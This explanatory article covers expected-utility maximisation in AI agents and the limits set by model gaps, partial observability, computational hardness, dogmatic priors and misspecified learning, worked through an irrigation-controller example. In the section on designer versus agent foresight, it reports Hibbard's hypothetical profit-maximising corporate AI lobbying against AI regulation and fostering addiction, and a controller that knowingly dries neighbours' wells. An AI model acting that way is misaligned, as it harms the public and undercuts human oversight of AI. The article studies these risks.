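# Expected-utility maximisation in AI agents and the problem of unforeseeable consequences

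## What an expected-utility maximiser calculates

Expected utility theory is an account of how to choose between actions with uncertain outcomes. Each possible outcome gets a number, its utility, which measures how desirable it is. An action's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities, and the theory recommends the action with the highest expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its modern form in 1944, and Leonard Savage extended it in 1954. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, call it the de facto theory of rationality in artificial intelligence.

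An agent that follows this rule can average only over the outcomes in its own model of the world. The problem of unforeseeable consequences arises when an action has an effect that the model leaves out. The agent gives that effect no weight, however large it is, and so may choose the wrong action even if its arithmetic is correct.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the basic calculation with a walker who wonders whether to carry an umbrella. For an action a with possible outcomes o, the formula is

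EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o)

where P(o | a) is the probability of the outcome if the walker takes the action, and U(o) is its utility. Rain has a probability of 0.6. Carrying the umbrella is worth 5 in any weather. Without it, a wet walk is worth 0 and a dry, unencumbered one 10, so leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the walker should take it. The sizes of the utilities matter here as well as their order. If the three outcomes were worth 4, 2 and 8, their ranking would be the same, but leaving the umbrella would win by 4.4 to 4.

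### From one choice to a stream of rewards

Artificial agents usually face many choices in a row. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from numerical rewards, divides this activity into steps. At each step the agent is in a state, which describes everything about the situation that is relevant to what happens next. The agent takes an action, and the environment responds with a new state and a reward, a number that the agent's builders designed it to accumulate. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each situation. The agent's model describes which outcomes are possible and how its actions bring them about.

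Rewards arrive at different times, and the agent adds them up at a discount. The discount factor, γ, is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and the agent multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ to the power t. The discounted sum of all rewards from now on is the return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, explains discounting using the example of a company's profits. A dollar invested today earns interest, so a dollar of next year's profit is worth a little less than a dollar today. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when the number of steps is infinite, provided the rewards are bounded.

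The agent cannot know the return in advance, so it ranks each action by the return it expects:

Q(a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | a]

E is the average over possible futures, weighted by their probabilities under the agent's model, assuming the agent follows its policy after taking action a. The agent chooses the action with the highest Q(a). Here, "expected utility" and "expected return" mean the same thing. The decision rule describes an idealised agent, and current AI systems may not work this way internally.

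Hibbard compares the computation to a game of chess in which the agent and the environment take turns. The agent values each possible action by averaging over the observations that might follow, weighted by the model's probabilities. At each of its future turns, it assumes that it will pick the best available action, multiplies that action's value by γ and adds the utility at that moment. These two steps alternate to produce a tree of all the future histories that the model allows. A history to which the model assigns zero probability adds nothing to any value on the tree.

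An expected-utility maximiser compares actions only by their average utility, weighted by probability. Ortega and colleagues point out that a perfectly rational agent in this sense is indifferent between two actions with the same expected utility, even if the results of one vary widely and those of the other hardly vary.

Much of the theory's authority comes from two theorems. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences between lotteries (gambles with known probabilities) satisfy four consistency axioms, there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Savage started from preferences between acts, without assuming any probabilities, and proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy his axioms chooses as if it had a utility function and a single set of subjective probabilities.

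Neither theorem yields a discounted sum of rewards. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) identifies the missing condition as a fifth axiom, added to von Neumann and Morgenstern's four. The axiom requires that when the same extra step is put before two possible futures, the strength of the agent's preference between them is multiplied by a factor γ set by that step. The utility of a whole history then equals the reward of its first step plus γ times the utility of the rest. When γ is the same number below 1 for every step, this is the return defined above. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) likewise finds that the plain sum of rewards needs a stronger constraint on preferences than the original axioms.

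All of these are conditions of consistency. An agent can satisfy every one of them and hold false beliefs about what its actions do.

### A choice between two irrigation systems

For example, a controller might have to permanently install one of two irrigation systems on a farm. Flooding the field earns a reward of 10 each season, and drip irrigation, which feeds water slowly to the roots, earns 8. The controller discounts future rewards with γ = 0.9 per season and counts the first harvest in full. A constant reward r that continues forever has a return of r / (1 − γ), so flooding is worth 10 / 0.1 = 100 and drip irrigation is worth 8 / 0.1 = 80. The controller therefore installs the flooding system.

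The agent's model leaves out salt. When water evaporates from the flooded field, its salt stays in the soil, and after ten seasons nothing grows there again. Flooding therefore brings ten harvests and then none, so its true value is 100 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰), or about 65.1.

| System | Reward per season | Value in the controller's model | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooding | 10 | 100 | 65.1 |
| Drip | 8 | 80 | 80 |

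The harvests that never come account for 34.9 of the 100 that the controller expected from flooding. Flooding led drip by only 20, so losing those harvests reverses the ranking and leaves the farm 14.9 worse off than drip would have. The controller's addition, its use of the decision rule and its beliefs about the first ten seasons were all correct.

### Four kinds of not-knowing

A decision-maker can be ignorant in several ways, and the controller's ignorance of salt is a particular one.

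Chance is the randomness that remains even with exact knowledge of how the world works. Suppose a flooded field earns 15 after a wet winter and 5 after a dry one, and the two are equally likely. The average is still 10 a season, so the controller still computes 100, though it cannot predict the next winter.

When the possible outcomes are known but their probabilities are not, the controller has to estimate from records, or guess, how often winters are wet or dry. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions* (2025) uses "aleatoric uncertainty" for chance and "epistemic uncertainty" for a lack of knowledge about the distribution or its parameters. Economists have a similar pair of terms. In *Black Swans and Financial Stability* (2025), Barth and Schreft follow Frank Knight in using "risk" for known events whose likelihood one can estimate and "uncertainty" for known events whose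 likelihood one cannot.

A hidden fact is already settled, but the agent lacks access to it. For example, there either is or isn't salty groundwater under a given field. A controller whose model covers both cases but doesn't determine which is true has incomplete information. Drilling a borehole would provide the answer.

An unforeseen consequence is an outcome, or a route to an outcome, that is absent from the model. The controller in the example has no variable for salt, so it cannot consider testing a borehole for it. Theorists call this unawareness. *Decision-theoretic approaches to non-knowledge in economics* (2014) treats it as different in principle from not knowing the probabilities over a complete list of states, because the list itself is incomplete. According to *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (2018), a learning agent whose decision model omits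 such a possibility also fails to capture its effect on expected utilities and on the best policy.

Being unaware of an outcome is different from giving it a low probability, though the two are easy to confuse. A controller that put the chance of salting at 10 percent would value flooding at 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 65.1 = 96.5. It would still choose flooding, but its calculation would include the harm, and evidence of salt could increase the weight the harm received. For this reason, Barth and Schreft, who work on financial crises, object to describing unimagined disasters as tail events or hundred-year storms. A tail event lies at the edge of a well-defined probability distribution, and nobody can place an event there without a roughly correct model of cause and effect, because a wrong model gives wrong estimates of what is rare.

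Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, build several of these distinctions into one formal framework. The agent's world has a fixed causal model, a set of equations for how each variable depends on the others, and background conditions that vary at random from one period to the next. The agent is also uncertain about the equations. That uncertainty is a matter of its own beliefs and could disappear if it learned the true equations, but the randomness would remain. The agent may also neglect a variable altogether.

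Their illustration is the story of a governor in colonial India who paid a bounty for dead cobras. Residents began to breed cobras for the money, many of the snakes escaped, and the city ended up with more of them than before. The governor could easily imagine the number of cobras rising, since he was trying to prevent it, but he did not foresee how a bounty could cause it.

### The agent's foresight and the designer's

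The governor both designed the bounty and decided to pay it. With an artificial agent, these roles belong to different parties, and each can fail to foresee something the other foresees.

Suppose the engineer who built the irrigation controller knows about salting, but gave the controller a model of only water and yields. The engineer can then foresee a consequence that the controller cannot. Economic theories of unawareness usually have the same arrangement, in which only the modeller who writes down the problem sees all the relevant states.

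The reverse can happen when an agent learns its own model. For example, a controller might learn a model of the whole region and correctly predict that flooding will dry up the neighbours' wells. Its reward counts only the farm's harvests, so the wells make no difference to its choice. The dry wells are an unpleasant surprise to the engineer, who never thought of them, even though the controller accurately predicted both their loss and its own return.

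Hibbard expects cases of this second sort to become typical. He contrasts a self-driving car with an imagined corporate AI. Human engineers built most of the car's model of the streets, and a passenger's own understanding of the world covers what it contains. The corporate AI learns a detailed model of society from conversations with all its customers. The chief executive cannot follow that model and simply orders the system to maximise profits. It might then promote a public movement against regulating AI, or encourage people to become addicted to it, though the executive intended neither. Hibbard concludes that designers of such systems will be unable to anticipate all the consequences of their instructions.

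Bowling and colleagues draw a related distinction between an agent's own goals and the goals a designer has in mind for it. The distinction matters because the two failures need different fixes. A better model would let the controller predict the salt and avoid it. It would not help the wells, because the controller already predicts the harm to them. Only a different reward or a prohibition would protect them.

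### Unexpected utility and its two parts

Unexpected utility is the difference between the utility an action actually brings and the utility the agent expected of it. Three quantities are involved: the actual return, G; the true expectation, E, which is the average return of the action in the world as it really is; and the agent's own expectation, Ê, which comes from its model. Adding and subtracting E splits the difference in two:

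G − Ê = (G − E) + (E − Ê)

The term G − E is chance, and E − Ê is model error. If good weather brings the actual return of a flooded field with wet and dry winters to 70, the unexpected utility is 70 − 100 = −30. Chance contributed +4.9 and model error −34.9, so the good weather masked part of the controller's mistake.

The chance term averages zero because E is the average of G. By the laws of large numbers, the average result over many independent repetitions of the same gamble is overwhelmingly likely to be close to the expectation. With the winters described above, the chance term for a single flooded field has a standard deviation (a measure of its typical size) of about 10.8. For the average over 100 such fields with independent weather, it is 1.1, and for 10,000 fields it is 0.1. Model error stays at −34.9 per field however many fields are averaged, so the average return settles at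 65.1 while the controller still calculates an expected return of 100.

Even chance averages out only within limits, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents as objections to long-run arguments for maximising expected utility. People make many important decisions only once or a few times, and the farm in the example gets one irrigation system and one sequence of winters. The laws of large numbers also require independent trials, and a drought that strikes a hundred neighbouring farms together is closer to one trial than to a hundred. Even when they apply, the laws make a result close to the average highly probable, not certain.

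Model errors can cancel out in a special case. Suppose the controller's model includes the fact that salting ruins the 20 percent of fields with salty groundwater, but doesn't identify those fields. The controller then values flooding at 93.0 everywhere, which is 27.9 too high on a salty field and 7.0 too low on any other. Across many fields, these errors add up to zero because the model includes both possibilities in the right proportions. If the model leaves out salting, the controller overvalues flooding by 34.9 on every field where salt builds up, and no errors in the other direction offset this.

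Experience with an action may not expose the error either. Halpern and colleagues define a steady state as one in which the agent's best action, given its beliefs, produces only observations that those beliefs can explain, so neither the beliefs nor the action change. In their invented example, a tribe performs a ritual before every dawn because it believes the sun would not rise otherwise. The tribe has never skipped a morning, so it has never made the observation that would refute this belief. The irrigation controller does eventually get contrary evidence, but its harvests average 10 for ten seasons, as its model predicts, and the soil is already ruined when the first harvest fails.

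## Acting on incomplete information

Suppose the engineers extend the irrigation controller's model to include salt, and the controller assigns a 30 percent chance to its field having salty groundwater. The expected utility of flooding is then 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 65.1 = 89.5, compared with 80 for drip irrigation. The controller would still flood the field, but it can now also calculate how much it would gain by finding out about the groundwater first.

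### Partially observable decision processes

The standard model for an agent acting on incomplete information is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. In *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) start from an ordinary Markov decision process, which has states, actions, rewards and probabilities of moving from one state to another. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. In a POMDP, the agent can't see the state. It receives only an observation after each action, and the model specifies how likely each observation is in each state.

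The agent begins with a prior, which is its probability for each state before it has any evidence. It takes an action a, receives an observation o, and uses Bayes' rule to revise its probabilities b into new ones, b′:

b′(s′) = P(o | s′, a) · [Σ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s)] / P(o | a, b)

The sum runs over all earlier states s and gives the probability that the action led to state s′. The agent multiplies this by the probability of seeing o in s′, then divides by the overall probability of o so that the new probabilities add up to 1. The resulting distribution is the agent's belief state.

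Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with a corridor of four squares, the third of which is the goal. The other three look identical, and the agent starts out equally unsure among them. When it tries to move east, it goes east nine times in ten and west otherwise, except that a wall at either end keeps it in place. If the agent tries to move east and does not see the goal, its probabilities for squares 1, 2 and 4 become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second such attempt, again without seeing the goal, they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74, so the agent has learned that it is probably at the east end, even though that square looks the same as the other two.

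The belief state contains everything in the agent's history that bears on its next choice. The agent can therefore treat beliefs as if they were states and value an action by averaging its consequences across the possible states, weighted by how probable it believes each one to be. Kaelbling and colleagues admit that this looks odd, since the agent seems to earn reward merely for believing that it is in a good state. They answer that the beliefs come from a correct model, so the probabilities match how often the agent really is in each state, but an agent with a wrong model has no such assurance.

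### The value of a soil test

The groundwater is a simple kind of hidden state because testing for it does not change it. *Case-Guided Sequential Assay Planning in Drug Discovery* (2026) likewise assumes that a candidate drug's properties are fixed and that each laboratory test only reveals them.

Suppose a perfect soil test is available before installation. In the 70 percent of cases without salt, the controller floods the field and gets 100. In the other 30 percent, it installs drip irrigation and gets 80. Its expectation before the test is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 80 = 94, compared with 89.5 if it has to choose without the test. The information is therefore worth about 4.5, and the controller should pay up to that amount for the test. The test improves the outcome only in salty fields, where it prevents a loss of 14.9.

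Real tests are sometimes wrong. If a cheaper test is right 90 percent of the time on either kind of field, Bayes' rule gives the following beliefs and values.

| Test result | Probability of result | Chance of salt | Flooding | Drip | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | – | 0.30 | 89.5 | 80 | Flooding |
| Positive | 0.34 | 0.79 | 72.3 | 80 | Drip |
| Negative | 0.66 | 0.05 | 98.4 | 80 | Flooding |

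The expectation with this test is 0.34 × 80 + 0.66 × 98.4 = 92.2, so the test is worth about 2.6.

A single test that is right only 70 percent of the time is worth nothing, because neither result would change the controller's decision. Even a positive result would raise the chance of salt only to 50 percent, at which flooding is still worth 82.6 and remains the better choice. Yet two such tests with independent errors are worth about 0.9 together, because two positives raise the chance of salt to 70 percent and make drip the better choice. A controller that valued each test separately would never run the first one, so it has to compare whole plans that specify what to do after each possible result.

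Delay also reduces the value of gathering information. If the farm lost a season's harvest waiting for the soil test, the controller would have to discount the 94 to 84.6, and flooding the field immediately would be better. Kaelbling and colleagues stress that there is no distinction in a POMDP between actions that gather information and actions that change the world, since most do both. For example, their robot can lose time by stopping to ask for directions, or learn that a corridor is a dead end by crashing into the wall.

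Free information never lowers the agent's expected utility, as the agent calculates it, because the agent can always ignore the result. The value of the information depends on the prior. In this example, the perfect test is worth most, about 8.5, when the chance of salt is 57 percent and the two systems have equal expected utility. Its value shrinks to zero as the controller approaches certainty in either direction.

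### Why agents cannot plan exactly

A plan for a POMDP is a tree. It starts with an action, then has a branch for each possible observation, and each branch leads to another action. With two actions and two observations, a five-step plan contains 31 choices of action, so there are 2³¹, or about 2.1 billion, possible plans. For ten steps, the number of plans has 308 digits.

An algorithm need not examine every plan, so complexity theorists study how the number of computing steps grows with a problem's size under the best possible algorithm. They call a problem tractable if that number grows no faster than some fixed power of the size, and they call the class of tractable problems P. NP contains the problems whose solutions are easy to check. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. A "complete" problem is at least as hard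 as every other problem in its class.

Researchers already had efficient methods for planning when the agent sees the state, which puts that problem in P. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved that planning for a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete when the agent sees the state only partially, and NP-complete when it makes no observations. They also showed that even after unlimited computation in advance, an agent probably could not act optimally with a modest amount of computation at each step.

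The logic puzzle 3SAT, which is NP-complete, illustrates where the difficulty comes from. The puzzle is a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three yes-or-no variables to have a particular value. In the decision-process version, one clause is chosen at random without telling the agent which. The agent sets the variables one at a time and pays a penalty if its settings violate the chosen clause. Since it could be any clause, the agent can be sure of avoiding the penalty only if its settings satisfy all of them. Finding the best policy therefore solves the puzzle.

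Planning can remain computationally hard even when an agent sometimes sees the true state. In *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that sees the true state half the time and nothing otherwise. Planning is still NP-hard because there is some chance that the agent never sees the state and has to act blind. If it receives partial clues when it can't see the state, planning is PSPACE-hard.

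Bovy and colleagues cite a proof that exact planning over an infinite future is undecidable even with discounting, which means that no algorithm can solve every case. In practice, discounting makes this less of a problem. In the irrigation example, all the seasons after the 66th together supply less than a thousandth of the return, so a planner can ignore them with little loss. The planner still faces the usual difficulties of solving a finite problem.

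Even a nearly optimal plan is also hard to find in general. In *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Lusena and colleagues (2001) found that, for several variants of the problem, efficient algorithms probably cannot guarantee a policy within a constant factor, or a constant amount, of the best, and for some variants definitely cannot.

These results concern the worst case, and some kinds of problem are easier. In *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026) assume that in every state the latest observation allows a correct guess of that state with at least a fixed probability, ρ. If ρ is one half, the chance of ten wrong guesses in a row is below one in a thousand. A correct guess makes the history before it irrelevant, so the planner can use a short stretch of recent history, even though it can never identify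 which guess was correct. Planning time then grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than exponentially.

Delayed harms fit this assumption badly. Suppose a farm might have any combination of twenty hidden hazards, none of which affects the early harvests. About a million possible states then look alike, so for any method of guessing, there is some state it would identify no more than about once in a million tries. The exponent in Dobson and colleagues' time bound is proportional to 1/ρ, so a ρ this small makes their guarantee useless.

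Most of these hardness results depend on unproved assumptions, one of which has recently failed. Golowich and colleagues had shown that planners could not run much faster than this on a closely related class of problems if the Exponential Time Hypothesis was true. The hypothesis holds that the time needed to solve 3SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted it in October 2026, with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. OpenAI had announced its own refutation a day earlier. The limit on planning speed is therefore no longer justified, but planning has not become faster. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input that could fit in a computer's memory.

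The NP and PSPACE results rest on the weaker and more widely held assumption that these classes are larger than P. Whether they are larger was still an open question in December 2026, when the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that he believes P and NP differ but sees no good approach to a proof. The undecidability result depends on no such assumption.

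More information can make planning harder. *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (2025) studies agents that can see in advance where their possible actions would actually lead. It finds that an agent can compute its best policy efficiently with one step of foresight, but that the problem is NP-hard with two or more. The extra information can only raise the reward an ideal agent could collect, but it also multiplies the combinations to compare.

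### What approximation does to the expectation

An agent that must predict the consequences of its actions in a complicated world has to approximate. Even applying Bayes' rule takes too much computation when there are very many states. For this reason, *Belief Embedding Tree Search* (2026) describes planners that search with approximate beliefs. The agent's estimate of expected utility can then differ from the true value even if its model is correct. This error shrinks if the agent has more time to compute, unlike the error caused by a variable missing from the model.

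Planning shortcuts can also remove an agent's reason to gather information. In a standard test problem, a tiger waits behind one of two doors, and the agent can open a door or listen first. If the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, opening one has an expected reward of −45, according to *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (2024). Listening carries only a small penalty and is usually accurate, so the agent should listen. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) examines a family of fast planners that reuse solutions to the fully observed problem, in which the agent knows where the tiger is. An agent that knew this would not need to listen, so these planners assign no value to what listening would reveal, and they cannot solve the original problem.

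*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) applies complexity theory to machines that choose by moral principles, including machines that compare the consequences of their actions. Stenseke illustrates the difficulty with a salad bar of 30 ingredients whose tastes interact. Judging all 1,073,741,823 possible salads at one per second would take about 34 years. He concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. The argument supports that conclusion for a machine that must find the best action in every case, but it does not rule out a machine that usually finds a good one. Dobson and colleagues note that people efficiently solve many problems that are hard in the worst case, because real problems have more structure.

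### When it is rational to stop exploring

Some problems of incomplete information would remain even with unlimited computing power. A Bayes-optimal agent can stay ignorant forever, even though it updates its prior perfectly and always takes the action with the highest expected return, counting the value of whatever it might learn.

Suppose an agent running a farm can sow a familiar crop that earns 8 every season or a new variety that earns either 10 every season or nothing. One season's trial would show which, and the agent could return to the familiar crop afterwards. The agent discounts earnings by a factor of 0.9 per season. If it gives the new variety a probability p of being the good kind, a trial is worth 100p + (1 − p) × 0.9 × 80 = 72 + 28p, compared with 80 for never trying it. The trial is therefore worthwhile only if p exceeds about 29 percent. An agent that starts at 25 percent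 sows the familiar crop every season, so it learns nothing about the new variety and its estimate stays at 25 percent. If the new variety is in fact good, the agent earns 2 less than it could every season.

A more patient agent would explore more readily. With γ = 0.99, the threshold falls to about 4 percent. But for any discount factor below 1, there is some prior at which the agent never runs the trial, because by its own estimate skipping the trial maximises expected utility.

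### The dogmatic prior

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved a general theorem about this weakness. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter proposed in 2000 as a model of ideal intelligence. AIXI's hypotheses include every environment that a computer program could generate, and it gives more prior probability to those with shorter programs. It maximises its expected discounted reward. No computer could run AIXI, but it appears to be the agent least likely to consider too few hypotheses.

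Which programs are short depends on the programming language. The choice of language matters little for an agent that only predicts, because changing it changes the number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter showed that the choice can be decisive for an agent that acts.

Leike and Hutter start with any computable policy π, such as "always do nothing", and an ordinary AIXI prior, ξ. They construct an environment, ν, that behaves exactly as ξ predicts for as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever departs from π, it receives a reward of 0 forever, which they call hell. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and values are scaled to the same range. They then define a new prior that gives ν a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number. With ε = 0.01, the agent is 99 percent sure that departing from π leads to hell.

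Experience cannot weaken this conviction while the agent follows π. Both hypotheses make the same predictions about everything that happens under π, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative weights unchanged. A deviation is worth 0 if ν is true and at most 1 if it is not, so its expected value is at most 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099. As long as the agent expects more than 0.01 from following π, doing so is the only optimal action. The agent therefore never deviates and never learns that ν is false, even though its prior gives the true environment some probability and its calculations are correct.

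An agent with a dogmatic prior can behave very poorly. In Leike and Hutter's example, an agent earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly. If the prior is built around a policy that gets every third bit right, AIXI predicts only a third of the bits correctly, whereas random guessing would get about half.

### What remains of the optimality claims

Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter later showed that every policy is Pareto optimal when the class contains all computable environments, so the property does not distinguish AIXI from other policies. For any policy and any rival, there is an environment that gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent makes the first policy's choice at the point where the two differ, and 0 forever if it makes the rival's.

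A second claim was that AIXI has the highest possible score on the Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence, which averages a policy's value over all computable environments, weighted by the prior. This remains true if the measure and the agent use the same prior. If the priors differ, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and there is a prior under which doing nothing scores almost the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. "Bayes-optimal" thus means best according to the agent's prior, which does not guarantee good performance in the actual world.

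One reply is that nobody would choose such a contrived prior. Leike and Hutter agree that it is unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. Allowing only programming languages that translate easily into a standard language and back would not necessarily exclude the dogmatic language. With ε = 0.01, translating ordinary programs into it takes only seven extra bits, and the reverse translation is also short if π is simple. This restriction also leaves open which language should be the standard.

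Another defence is that AIXI learns, since its estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value as it follows that policy. This is correct, but it covers only the actions the agent takes, as with the tribe that performs its ritual before every dawn. Leike and Hutter note more substantial exceptions. An agent that cares only about the next reward has no reason to fear hell. A Bayes-optimal agent also approaches the best possible performance in fully observed environments where it can always get back to any state, provided that it looks further and further ahead as time passes.

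Later work has mostly confirmed the problem. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the proof to classes of environments that do not contain the agent's own mixture of hypotheses. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues find that dogmatic beliefs can also arise in Bayesian agents that predict their own actions along with the rest of the world. They call exploration a critical open challenge.

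The usual remedy is to make the agent explore more than maximising expected utility would require. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) reviews three designs that do this. A Thompson sampling agent draws one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. With the prior above, about one draw in a hundred would be a hypothesis other than ν, so the agent would sooner or later disobey π and discover that no hell follows. BayesExp explores whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold that falls over time. Both agents approach the best available performance on average over time in every computable environment. The third design, Inq, has a stronger guarantee, which Leike and Hutter had listed as impossible, that the shortfall itself goes to zero.

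Agents such as BayesExp escape the dogmatic prior because they explore instead of only maximising expected utility. But this exploration also leads them to try actions that really are harmful. Leike and Hutter point out that BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous, and it cannot undo some of them.

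## Consequences missing from the agent's model

Exploration can correct an agent with a dogmatic prior because one of its hypotheses is true. The original irrigation controller has no true hypothesis to discover, because its model has no variable for salt.

### Why a missing possibility differs from an improbable one

A second controller has a model that includes salt but gives it a probability of one in a million. At first it behaves like the original controller, and both would install the flooding system.

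Evidence separates them. Suppose six observations arrive before installation, each of them ten times as likely on a salty field as on a healthy one. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is a multiplication:

odds of salt afterwards = odds before × P(observation | salt) / P(observation | no salt)

Six such observations multiply the odds by a million, so the second controller assigns salt a probability of about 50 percent. A seventh would raise it to 91 percent and make drip irrigation the better choice. The original controller has no odds to multiply because its model doesn't include salt. Even if its engineers added salt with a probability of exactly zero, no amount of evidence would raise that probability.

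A perfect soil test also has a different value for each controller. For the second, it is worth almost nothing at the start but about 1.4 after five observations, when the chance of salt has reached 9 percent. For the original controller, the test is always worthless because salt has no effect in its model, so no result could change a decision.

Assigning a consequence zero probability is different from leaving it out of the model. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) defines a state of the world as a list of the consequence that each available act would have. Two acts and two consequences make four states. A person may assign zero probability to one of the four and readmit it later. If the person discovers a third consequence, there are nine states, and they could not have assigned any probability, even zero, to the five new ones beforehand.

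One example of a connection wrongly left out of a model comes from Panama, where French doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. Mosquitoes bred in the bowls and spread yellow fever. The doctors knew about both the bowls and the disease but did not suspect a link between them.

### Small and grand worlds

Savage thought that his theorem about expected utility applied only within limits, which he explained with two proverbs in a passage that his son quotes in *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020). "Look before you leap" stands for Savage's own approach, in which an agent considers all the possible results of its plans in advance. "You can cross that bridge when you come to it" stands for the opposite approach. *Making decisions in large worlds* uses the proverbs to define a small world as one where it is always feasible to look before leaping, and a large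 world as one where one cannot cross some bridges before coming to them.

Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, reports that Savage called it "preposterous" to apply his theory outside a small world. Binmore objects that modern Bayesians treat the theory as the rational way to choose in all circumstances.

Savage called the world in full detail the grand world. A small world lumps many grand-world states together. For example, the controller's state "wet winter" covers both fields where salt is building up and fields where it isn't. The model lists "ten a season" as a definite consequence of flooding, but in the grand world this is a gamble. The small world still gives the right answer if its values match the averages over the states it lumps together. The controller cannot check this, because doing so requires distinctions that its model leaves out.

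Savage's theorem does not guarantee that an agent's list of states is complete. AIXI's list covers every computable environment, but agents that engineers can build have shorter lists.

### What an agent learns when all its hypotheses are false

*The Probabilistic Foundations of Rational Learning* (2017) applies the same distinction between small and large worlds to learning. In a small world, the learner fully knows the structure of its situation, whereas in a large one it may fail to anticipate something relevant. Its hypotheses may then all be false, which means its model is misspecified.

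Suppose that salt does milder damage on another farm, so that seven harvests in ten are good. The controller there considers two explanations. Healthy soil would give nine good harvests in ten, and thirsty soil would give six. It starts with even odds. After 50 seasons with 35 good harvests, Bayes' rule has multiplied the odds in favour of thirsty soil by

(0.6 / 0.9)³⁵ × (0.4 / 0.1)¹⁵ ≈ 740

The controller now assigns a 99.9 percent probability to the soil being too dry. Both of its hypotheses are false, but this one's figure of six in ten is closer to the truth than the other's nine in ten. The obvious remedy for dry soil is more water, which adds more salt.

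Robert Berk proved in 1966 that Bayesian learning generally behaves this way. If the observations are independent and some technical conditions hold, the learner's probability concentrates on whichever hypotheses are closest to the truth. The measure of closeness for a hypothesis h is

D(h) = Σ P(o) · log [P(o) / P_h(o)]

where P(o) is the true probability of an observation and P_h(o) is its probability under the hypothesis. D is zero only if the two match. Here it is about 0.02 for thirsty soil and 0.15 for healthy soil. More data makes the controller more confident, but its confidence reflects only a comparison between the hypotheses it has.

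In Berk's theorem, the learner only observes. When an agent's own actions affect what it observes, the closest hypothesis can change with the action, and the agent may never settle on one hypothesis. In *Unintended Consequences*, Halpern and colleagues describe an agent that repeatedly chooses between left and right. It is sure that one pays out 75 percent of the time and the other 50 percent, but it doesn't know which. Both actually pay out 50 percent of the time.

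If the agent keeps choosing right, it wins half the time, as it would expect if left were the better option. Ten wins and ten losses multiply the odds in favour of left by (4/3)¹⁰, or about 18. It eventually switches to left, where the same results favour right, so it keeps switching forever. Nothing it sees is impossible under its hypotheses, so it never has to discard them. Halpern and colleagues describe such failures to converge as a consistent theme of recent economic research on misspecified models.

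Sometimes an agent observes something that has zero probability under all its hypotheses. Bayes' rule then fails because it would require dividing by zero, so the agent needs another rule for enlarging its model.

### Reverse Bayesianism

Karni and Vierø's proposal is the best-known rule of this kind. When ordinary Bayesian learning eliminates some states, it scales up the probabilities of the rest in proportion. Reverse Bayesianism adds states and scales the old ones down in proportion. For any two old events E and F that had positive probability,

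P₁(E) / P₁(F) = P₀(E) / P₀(F)

where P₀ is the agent's probability before the discovery and P₁ its probability afterwards.

Suppose a controller thinks a bad harvest was caused by drought with 60 percent probability, pests with 30 percent and frost with 10 percent. It then becomes aware that salt could also be the cause and gives it 20 percent. The other three must keep their old proportions within the remaining 80 percent, so they fall to 48, 24 and 8 percent.

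Karni and Vierø derive the rule from axioms about preferences. Under the central axiom, the discovery doesn't change the agent's preferences between acts that differ only in the old states. For example, one bet might pay 1 unit of utility if drought was the cause, and another might pay 2 if pests were. Before the discovery each is worth 0.6, so the agent is indifferent. Neither bet pays anything if the cause was salt, so learning about salt seems to give no reason to prefer one of them. The agent stays indifferent only if it still considers drought twice as likely as pests.

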